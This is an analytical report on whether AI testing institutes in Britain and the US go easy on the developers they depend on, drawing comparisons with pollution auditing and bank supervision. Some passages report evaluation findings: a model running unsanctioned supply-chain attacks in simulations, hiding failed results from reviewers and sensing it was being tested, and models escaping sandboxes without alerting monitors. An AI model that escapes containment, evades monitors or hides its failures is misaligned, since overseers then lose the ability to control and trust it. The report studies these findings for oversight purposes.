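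The argument is weaker for Britain than for the United States. An American developer that fell out with UK AISI could still get expert testing from CAISI and the NSA, and in 2024 Meta chose the American institute and neglected the British one.

A developer can also punish an institute without withdrawing access. It could send the next model a week late, keep the safeguards on, or let a less experienced engineer answer the testers' questions. Outsiders would probably not notice, so the developer's reputation would not suffer. Suppose a critical report has an even chance of reducing the value of every later test by a fifth in this way. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 9 = 0.9, twice the expected loss from a one-in-twenty chance of losing access altogether.

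Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, said that Britain should not need developers' permission to look inside their systems and could make transparency a condition of operating there (IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). That would address the threat that developers might end access. They could still penalise an institute that criticised them in less obvious ways, unless the law also fixed dates, safeguards and the help that testers can expect.

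### Reports that named a model

The joint British and American reports of late 2024 named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in their titles, as UK AISI's list of posts shows, but naming a model is not the same as criticising it. The clearest criticism came on 28 September 2026, when UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). UK AISI added in the subtitle that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models, and linked to a full testing report so that OpenAI and outside researchers could examine the method. A day later, Constantin (2026) reported the finding under the headline *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

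The timing makes this good evidence against the worry. Four days before publication, Politico revealed that the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. On 25 September Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Officials anxious to please OpenAI had good reason to delay publication by a few weeks.

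The institute may have been brave, but the calculation is also consistent with a less flattering explanation. It may have thought that staying silent would gain it little, because an institute that might lose access anyway has less to protect. If there were a one-in-ten chance before each test that access would end for good for some unrelated reason, V would fall from 9 to about 4.3. With p at 0.2, the threshold for publishing would fall from 1.8 to about 0.85.

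OpenAI kept working with UK AISI, and TRT Haber reported that the company later let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The institute then published another result that was uncomfortable for OpenAI, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. UK AISI named Mythos 5 in its August incident report, and four weeks later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. This sequence fits the worry that developers will withhold access from an institute that criticises them, but the White House's request is a more likely cause. Access later resumed. On 2 December UK AISI published results from testing a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

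So both developers probably kept supplying unreleased models after a critical report named one of their models. We can't learn much about p from two cases. If p were 0.2 for each report, the chance that neither developer would leave is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If p were 0.05, the chance would be about 90%. We would need 14 critical reports in a row without a withdrawal before a p of 0.2 looked unlikely, meaning that it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

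The named reports also contain passages that a developer would welcome. In the summary of its December paper, UK AISI warned that it had disabled the safeguards and that its results did not reflect the models' performance in public use. OpenAI made much the same point in its reply. In the September report, the institute compared Astra's behaviour with earlier incidents involving Anthropic, Meta and its own laboratory. These passages are accurate, and a fair tester would include them without being asked.

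### Pooled results and a code name

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together the results of two years of testing. The institute described the report as its first public analysis of the trends it had observed, although it had been evaluating advanced models since November 2023.

Pooling results across developers helps a minister who wants to know how quickly models' hacking skills are growing, because that question needs a trend across many models. It is much less useful to a hospital choosing between two products. In December 2025 the institute found that it could get around the protections of every system it had tested. This criticism applies to all the developers at once, and a buyer cannot tell from it whose protections held out longest. No single company has much reason to be angry about it, which is probably part of its appeal to an institute that needs the goodwill of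 them all.

The institute's work on monitoring combines the two approaches. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used tests of unreleased models to study how easily an overseer could catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The researchers concluded that many of the properties that make this detection possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

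One experiment used a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor checked the model's actions but could not read its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The newest model in the study escaped in 32% of its attempts. UK AISI referred to it by the code name DERWENT and did not disclose its developer.

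In this one case, the institute does not seem to have used anonymity to shield developers from criticism. It named Anthropic alongside the worst result and withheld the developer's name for a milder one, identifying the model only as DERWENT. It most likely used a code name because the developer had not yet announced the model. But readers cannot check this, or tell whether DERWENT comes from a company whose other models have already done badly.

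### Who reads a report before the public does?

There is no public rule on whether developers see UK AISI's drafts, but they clearly see some results early. OpenAI included findings from the institute in Astra's system card on release day, weeks before the institute published its own report on the model. UK AISI and Anthropic published their analyses of the Mythos 5 incident on the same day in October, which strongly suggests they had spoken beforehand.

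An institute has good reasons to show a developer a draft report before publishing it. The developer's engineers may notice that the testers set up the model wrongly, and they need time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it. The risk is that the developer also negotiates over tone, and that officials give way because they will have to ask the same people for access to the next model.

An institute's freedom to criticise a developer depends on whether the developer may only comment on a report or must consent to its publication. Security researchers often give a software company a fixed period to fix a flaw and then publish whether or not it has done so. A similar rule would suit an institute. Everyone would know in advance that a report was coming, so a company would have less reason to treat publication as hostile, and officials would have less to decide in each case.

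The government also sees findings before publication, as the Prime Minister did with those on GPT-6.2 Astra, and ministers have their own reasons to prefer certain timing or wording. In the United States, CAISI's sudden silence in 2026 may have had more to do with the White House than with any developer.

### Has an institute ever advised against a release?

No case is publicly known. Fear of losing access should affect this kind of advice most, because a delay can cost a developer far more than an awkward report. If p were 0.5 for such advice, the institute would give it publicly only when it was worth more than 4.5 tests.

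A simpler explanation for the institute never publicly objecting to a release is that ministers kept it out of release decisions altogether in its founding paper. It may still object in private. The AI Security Institute writes that its collaborations with companies "enable us to support their safety-related decisions", which could include telling a developer that a filter is not ready.

An institute can also have a conflict of interest that has nothing to do with access. If it has helped a developer design a safeguard, it has some stake in reporting that the safeguard works. Accountants call this the self-review threat, and it applies equally to a supervisor that gives advice.

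When a model has been stopped, a company or a part of government other than the AI institute has usually done it. The clearest case is the US Commerce Department's export controls of June 2026, and it is unclear whether the testers at CAISI, which is part of the same department, had any say. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, in which security leaders protested against the controls, asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing risk. That request would have made little sense if a published assessment had supported the controls.

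The delays of autumn 2026 were the companies' own decisions. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the early training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Burnham had spoken to him two days earlier, but there is no sign that the Prime Minister or the institute asked for the delay.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute made its broadest criticism of the industry in a four-page letter to Burnham from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. 10 Downing Street published the letter on 30 November, and the Prime Minister quoted from it before a parliamentary committee the same day.

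The directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and they saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

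Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Even partial automation worried them. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

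The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) summarised some less quoted passages that bear directly on the institute's position. Companies increasingly use their most powerful models inside their own laboratories for months before release, and they may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers therefore risk learning late what AI can do. Developers also set their own limits for acceptable risk, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to them. This complaint is unusually direct for a partner because it describes what the partnership has failed to give the institute.

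The letter shows that the institute is willing to say alarming things, but it is weaker evidence that the institute is willing to anger a particular company. The letter's central criticism applies to every developer, so none has a special reason to retaliate, and several publicly agreed with it. On the day the letter appeared, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. For criticism like this, p is probably close to zero.

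Faisal's account does include more pointed findings from the institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. It missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. In 85% of runs it suspected that someone was examining it. These figures would matter a great deal to a company planning to use the model to check other models' work.

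The institute also depends on developers for information, and some of the letter's most striking evidence came from them. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Faisal points out that nobody has independently audited either figure, and the directors acknowledged that many of their statistics came from developers' internal assessments. Such numbers alarm a government, but they also advertise the product to customers and investors. An institute without access would lose this information as well as the tests, so V is larger than a count of tests suggests.

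The directors' proposal was milder than their assessment of the problem. The institute plans to draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risk. The directors may have chosen this approach out of tact towards the developers, or equally because they are public servants, who leave it to ministers to ask Parliament for a law.

### Why published reports cannot show what was withheld

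Counting an institute's critical reports shows that it sometimes criticises developers, but not how often it chose not to, because nobody publishes the total number of serious findings. If one institute made four serious findings and another made twenty, and each published four critical reports, their records would look the same from outside.

The same problem distorts the evidence on retaliation. If officials publish mainly when they expect a developer to take it calmly, most of the reactions we see will be calm. OpenAI's behaviour after September would then be weak evidence of how it might have reacted to a report the institute decided not to write. Even if p is low for published findings, it could be high for the rest.

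Even a complete set of reports would leave out the tests that nobody ran. An official who expects trouble may choose a less awkward question at the start, leaving no result to withhold. UK AISI's own cautions don't reveal such gaps. When it wrote after the Zero Energy test that the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared", as Engadget quoted it, it meant that its tests had measured a minimum, not that it had unpublished results.

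Further evidence could come from how institutes treat models that anyone can download. The developers of these models cannot end access to them, so an institute can criticise them without risking its access. If an institute were consistently harsher about them than about equally flawed closed models from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, fear of losing access would be a plausible reason. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and British and American officials have political reasons to be hard on them.

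A public register would be better. The institute would record each test when it began and later add either the result or a reason for not publishing it. A code name could protect an unannounced model, as DERWENT's did, as long as the institute revealed the name after release. A parliamentary committee could inspect the confidential entries. UK AISI could start now, because none of this requires power over developers. It would still depend on their cooperation, since they could refuse to take part in registered tests.

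### Staff who move in both directions

The institutes are tied to the companies through staff as well as access. Several of UK AISI's senior staff came from developers and can go back. A researcher who hopes to join a developer next year has a personal reason to soften criticism of it, even if the law guarantees the institute access. In the terms of the calculation, compelled access sets the institute's threshold at zero but does not change the individual's.

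Career incentives could also encourage criticism. Researchers build careers on findings that other researchers respect, and developers hire people who are good at breaking models. Eight people put their names to the monitoring report, which reflects badly on several companies' products. That is at least a sign that people inside the institute do not expect critical work to ruin their careers.

Matt Clifford's lobbying role at Anthropic is the best documented recent conflict of interest, although it concerns the research funder ARIA, which he chairs, rather than an institute. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister what assessment of the conflict had taken place beforehand, and how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too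 serious to manage through recusal, where a person steps back from particular decisions.

Institute staff know things that rival developers would pay for. A tester who moves from UK AISI to one developer may have seen another's unreleased model, its weaknesses and its internal data. A waiting period between jobs would reduce the risk of the tester passing this on, but it would also make it harder for the institute to hire people who could earn much more elsewhere. The government would probably have to pay departing staff during the wait.

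### The chair's investments

Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, is a technology investor and entrepreneur. He had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, before the government asked him in 2023 to lead the taskforce that became the institute. The government said at the time that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them.

If the chair of an AI institute owns shares in Anthropic, selling them is a better remedy than recusal, because a chair who stepped back from every decision about Anthropic could hardly lead a body that tests its models. After the sale, the chair would no longer profit directly from a favourable report. Selling does not remove friendships with founders or the prospect of investing in the industry again, so the public has to rely on disclosure for those conflicts.

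Share ownership has become a wider problem since Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026. An institute's unpublished finding about a listed developer's next model could move the share price, so anyone who has read a draft has information that traders would want. That includes testers, ministers and their advisers, and staff who joined from a developer and kept its shares. A ban on owning shares in any company whose models the institute tests would address most of the problem.

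### A research fund with developers' money

UK AISI also funds outside research, and reports that it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. Part of this funding goes through the Alignment Project, which the institute leads and developers co-finance. The project supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic was among its first backers in 2025, and OpenAI joined later.

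The case for accepting developers' money is straightforward. Developers profit from the technology, so it is fair for them to help pay for research into its dangers. The grants go to outside researchers who might otherwise have no funding. Developers also benefit from the results, so they have an honest reason to contribute.

The fund still gives companies one more thing to withdraw. If a developer's contributions were worth as much to the institute as one future test, V would rise from 9 to 10, and with p at 0.2 the threshold for publishing criticism would rise from 1.8 to 2. The institute could avoid this small increase by asking for the whole contribution at the start, since a company cannot take back what it has already paid.

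Which projects a fund supports deserves more attention than how much money it provides. A company that helps finance a fund may prefer research that makes its products easier to sell over research on whether anyone should build them. Applicants may guess this preference and not submit proposals for the second kind of research. Independent reviewers, with no representatives of the funding companies among them, would limit the companies' influence on which proposals are chosen. Their influence on what applicants propose is harder to detect, because a fund has no record of applications that nobody sent.

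## What did the 2025 change from "safety" to "security" alter?

In 2025 the British and American governments each renamed their institute, dropping the word "safety", and told its staff what to concentrate on. Developers can put pressure on an institute by withholding models or money, but they cannot change its job in this way.

### Britain sets bias aside

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but said Britain could not enjoy the benefits of AI unless it reduced the risks (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

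According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the AI Security Institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would assess models with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, which oversees policing. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

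Kyle also promised in that announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the founding paper of 2023, which gave bias as an example of the societal harms the institute should test for. The institute had also tested for effects on society, according to Rachovitsa.

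Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation in *Letter AI Security Institute*, addressed to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee. He told her that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through work on the responsible adoption of AI and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop remedies for discrimination. As he described them, neither programme involved testing models before release.

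That gap matters more because the Munich announcement also included an agreement to explore uses of Anthropic's Claude in public services. A government chatbot that gave worse advice to people from some backgrounds would not count as a security risk. Yet the government's plans made such a failure more likely, while its best testers would now concentrate on other things.

Kyle also widened the institute's work. He told Onwurah that he had instructed it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which includes models from developers that have signed no agreement with Britain. He warned that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute describes its mission broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and developing ways to reduce them.

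### "Pro-innovation" in Washington

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced the change in a Commerce Department statement on 3 June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also said the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards".

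Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next day, found this language somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". Lutnick's complaint was also a poor description of the old institute, which had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

The tasks he set for CAISI changed less than his reasons suggested. It would still sign voluntary agreements, test models and help industry write voluntary standards. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that its primary role appeared to be "more or less the same", and also treated its position as industry's main contact in government as a continuation. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy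 group that wants the government to oversee AI.

Lutnick emphasized foreign competition. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, report on the international AI race, and check adversaries' models for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system.

### The third American name

NIST now officially uses the institute's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name was in use by 12 October, a few weeks after President Trump's order on terminology.

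For now, "Super Intelligence" covers the same technologies that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, although Trump gave officials 60 days to develop a possible new definition. The centre's six tasks are almost word for word the ones Lutnick set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". This renaming therefore changed very little, but it may confuse people because researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities.

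NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the renamed group has six task groups, including one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. Rachovitsa reports that NIST had earlier told scientists who work with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. So removing a term does not always mean that NIST has stopped working on the subject. But NIST has published no records of the consortium's meetings, so outsiders cannot tell how much work the bias group does.

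### What the institutes did afterwards

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Bias and free speech left out; criminal misuse added | Still voluntary testing and standards; more emphasis on foreign rivals |
| Risks tested | Weapons, hacking, weak safeguards, loss of control | "Demonstrable" risks, mainly weapons and hacking |
| Partners | The same developers; closer links with defence and police | More developers than before; growing involvement of the White House |
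| Publications | Continued, including critical reports on named models | Fewer after June 2026 |
| Power to compel developers | None before or after | None before or after |

Rachovitsa argues that both institutes now focus only on security risks. She defines AI security as protecting models and infrastructure from outside attackers, and AI safety as the full range of risks to people and society, intended or not. By that definition, UK AISI still does a lot of safety work. It tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack forbidden targets when no outsider was attacking or misusing the model. Its study of how easily people can monitor AI agents concerns the same danger, a system that does things nobody asked for. The British government has stretched "security" to include loss of control.

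Her argument is stronger on harm to society. She found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" in its public materials with the vaguer "societal resilience", and had dropped references to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to individual welfare. She also objects to the American focus on demonstrable risks, because a risk stays speculative until somebody studies it. UK AISI's accident with Mythos 5 in July 2026 supports her on this. A tester who had waited for proof that agents would attack strangers during an evaluation would have started work too late to help prevent it. CAISI has since moved somewhat beyond weapons and hacking. NIST lists CAISI guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents while they train and evaluate models.

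The new vocabulary met resistance abroad. Rachovitsa reports that Britain and the United States proposed renaming the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which members run joint tests, and that the network rejected the new name. The United States stayed out of the second and third joint exercises, while Britain helped lead them. The director of South Korea's institute responded that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

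The two institutes differ most in what they publish. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, referred to this reporting in a letter of 26 June to Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's new role in testing models, but asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because open results help other researchers.

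CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. Budd's examples of useful publications were also about Chinese models, made by DeepSeek. The joint British and American reports of 2024, by contrast, were about American models.

The difference has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so CAISI needed no permission to test it and had no company secrets to protect. But as a result, Americans can learn much more from their government about Chinese models than about the American models most of them use. If this continues, CAISI's publications will look more like help for American companies against their rivals than like safety research.

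### Secrecy and intervention

Security work gives an institute more reason for secrecy, because testers who use classified knowledge about weapons cannot explain all their methods. Secrecy also benefits developers, since embarrassing results may stay classified. The agreements of May 2026 allow classified testing.

On the day of the British renaming, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, welcomed the prospect that UK AISI might investigate the dangers of military use. Frontier models are vulnerable to hacking, and an adversary might extract sensitive data that a model was trained on. But she feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear models for defence before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

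An army that depends on a model has a strong interest in testing it honestly, which partly answers Khlaaf. It has much less interest in publishing a bad result, since enemies would read it too. A government that has already promised to adopt the technology may also prefer not to ask for the test. UK AISI's links with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory could therefore improve its testing while leaving the public less informed about it.

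Developers did not appear to object to the new framing. Amodei gave a supportive quote for the Munich announcement, and OpenAI later asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

But governments are also most willing to coerce companies over security, and they already have the laws to do it. The Commerce Department has no obvious reason to act on a finding that a chatbot is biased, but a finding that a model could help foreign hackers fits the export controls it already enforces. Lutnick used those controls against Anthropic in June 2026, a year after promising that standards would no longer limit innovators.

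Developers may worry about this even if CAISI's testers had no part in the decision. An engineer who reports a jailbreak to CAISI is now telling colleagues of the officials who shut down Fable 5 over one. There is less reason to expect companies to speak freely to a partner without powers when that partner's department can take a product off the market overnight.

### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post's anonymous sources, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Anthropic had been fighting bitterly with the administration for months. Officials removed Burns after realising he had worked for the company, according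 to the Post's account in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

The department's version was milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, reported that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and why, but in both Burns lost the job within days of getting it.

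A former Anthropic employee who tests Anthropic's models has a conflict of interest, but the published accounts do not mention anyone proposing recusal or a sale of shares. They also focus on Anthropic, although Burns had worked at OpenAI too and CAISI also tests its models. This suggests that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic mattered more than the conflict of interest. The evidence is thin, though. It rests on unnamed sources, and the Anthropic job was more recent, so it would have been the more serious conflict anyway.

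If the Post is right, the case shows that political pressure could bias CAISI's testing even if no company lobbied for it, which makes the danger distinct from regulatory capture. CAISI's staff would know that a director had lost his job over a link to a company the White House disliked. A tester might then hesitate to report that Anthropic's next model was safer than its rivals, but not that it was less safe. Outsiders would therefore have reason to doubt CAISI's results on every developer, including the accurate ones.

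Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not explain why. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on security, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that it was absent from the programme, although the Commerce Department took part.

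### Independence from ministers

The White House had been getting more involved with CAISI since the spring. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report in The Information. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the same two men. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That reason is sensible as far as it goes, because a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it doesn't reach decision-makers.

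The trouble is that Kratsios and Cairncross also make AI policy, and Budd had asked them to let CAISI publish. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts instead.

A law requiring developers to hand over their models would not end political control of testing, because the White House could still decide who ran the tests and whether anyone read the results. It could even make that control more worrying, because officials with a grudge against one developer could demand its models, and the company could no longer refuse.

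Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants a law that would make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Permanence would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI, but would not by itself protect a director from dismissal or a report from suppression. A fixed term of office, a requirement to give reasons for a dismissal and a deadline for publishing results would protect them better. These measures have drawbacks, because elected governments answer for national security, and intelligence agencies may be slow to share secrets with a body that ministers cannot control.

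British ministers have interfered less. Ian Hogarth chaired the institute before and after the renaming, and it has kept publishing awkward findings. But it has little formal protection either. Kyle announced in a press release that it would no longer work on bias and told Parliament afterwards. A later minister could end its work on loss of control the same way.

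## What does close supervision do in other industries?

AI institutes have published too few critical reports for anyone to measure whether closeness to developers makes them lenient. Other industries have had inspectors for decades, and their experience helps to separate three possible causes of leniency: familiarity with the people being inspected, dependence on a company's money, and a double mandate, in which one agency both promotes and polices an industry. An AI institute may face all three at once, and each needs a different remedy.

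### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about dependence comes from Gujarat, in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant in the study chose and paid a private firm to measure its pollution three times a year.

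The audit system was strict on paper. An audit firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

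The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the auditors.
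- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit on airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

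The engineers did not find the auditors' cluster of readings just under the limit, so plants had not been keeping their pollution at that level. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

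About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping these reduces the estimated difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

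The dirtiest plants made almost all of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

Auditors visited plants on the same schedule under both systems, so the experiment provides evidence mainly about dependence and little about familiarity. It can't show that the source of the auditors' pay was decisive, because the researchers changed four things at once and had too few plants to test each separately. Duflo and colleagues argued that the changes depended on each other. Without checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings, and with checks alone, a plant could still choose a lenient auditor. The regulator also approved the changes and joined the study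 team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. An agency that cared less about accurate audits might not get the same results.

Public funding gives UK AISI only part of this protection, because a developer can still withhold its next model, just as a plant could decline to rehire its auditor.

The random checks would be easier to copy. A second institute could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests and compare the results. Developers would have to keep the original version of the model available, since two versions with the same name can give different results.

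### Two supervisors at the same banks

Comparing strict and lenient bank supervisors is hard because American banks can partly choose who supervises them. A bank that expects trouble may pick the more lenient agency, which would make that agency's banks look worse. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using a 1994 law under which state and federal examiners take turns at many banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The law fixes the order in advance, so it doesn't depend on the bank's health or preference.

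The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve for its member banks and from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. State and federal examiners use the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5, and a worse rating can raise a bank's insurance costs. The researchers compared ratings from 1996 to 2010. If the two groups were equally strict, each would make roughly half of the upgrades and half of the downgrades.

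| Type of bank | Downgrades made by federal examiners | Upgrades made by federal examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve members | 73% | 35% |
| Other state-chartered banks | 60% | 46% |
| All banks in the study | 62% | 45% |

The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital to absorb losses after a federal examination.

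Banks whose federal ratings had been much worse than their state ratings were more likely to get into serious trouble later. An increase of one standard deviation in that gap was associated with about a 40% higher likelihood. A stricter rating isn't necessarily more accurate, but this pattern suggests that the state examiners had missed or tolerated real problems. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) could not prove that leniency caused the trouble, and in the journal version of their paper they wrote only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective.

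State examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was weak, and the gap widened by about half when unemployment was one standard deviation higher. State officials probably did not want to endanger local jobs and lending when both were scarce. Examiners were stricter in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced staff.

Fees may also have made state examiners more lenient. State agencies charge banks for supervision, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for these examinations. State examiners were more lenient towards larger banks, which pay larger fees. But larger banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily move to another supervisor, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the fees.

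One study found no support for the common suspicion that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. It used CVs from a networking website to work out how often each state's examiners moved to the financial sector. States where more examiners did so were stricter, perhaps because they had employed better people. This is mildly reassuring for institutes that exchange staff with developers, but the study compared state averages, so it cannot rule out that individual examiners softened ratings.

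State and federal examiners visited the same banks in turn, so differences in contact probably don't explain the gap. State officials' local stake explains it better, and that stake resembles a double mandate even though nobody had told them to promote banks. British ministers have a similar stake when they want AI companies to invest in the country. If the parallel holds, pressure on UK AISI would be greatest when the economy is weak and a developer is promising jobs.

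The study also found that once federal and state examiners began taking turns, ratings became more lenient than at comparable banks outside the system. Previously, both had supervised the banks throughout. If the British and American institutes divided models between them to save time, they could likewise lose the stricter institute's findings on the models it didn't examine.

### Examiners inside New York's largest banks

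The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, is a better example of familiarity. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong (Beim's Senate testimony, 2014). Dudley gave him unlimited access on the condition that the results stay secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). The report later became public.

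Some of the New York Fed's supervisors had offices inside the banks. Examiners relied on good relationships with bankers and often believed that a "non-confrontational style" helped them do their jobs, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. Beim wrote in a report, quoted in Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), that a number of people believed supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less forceful in finding and pursuing problems. One supervisor described his experience as regulatory capture.

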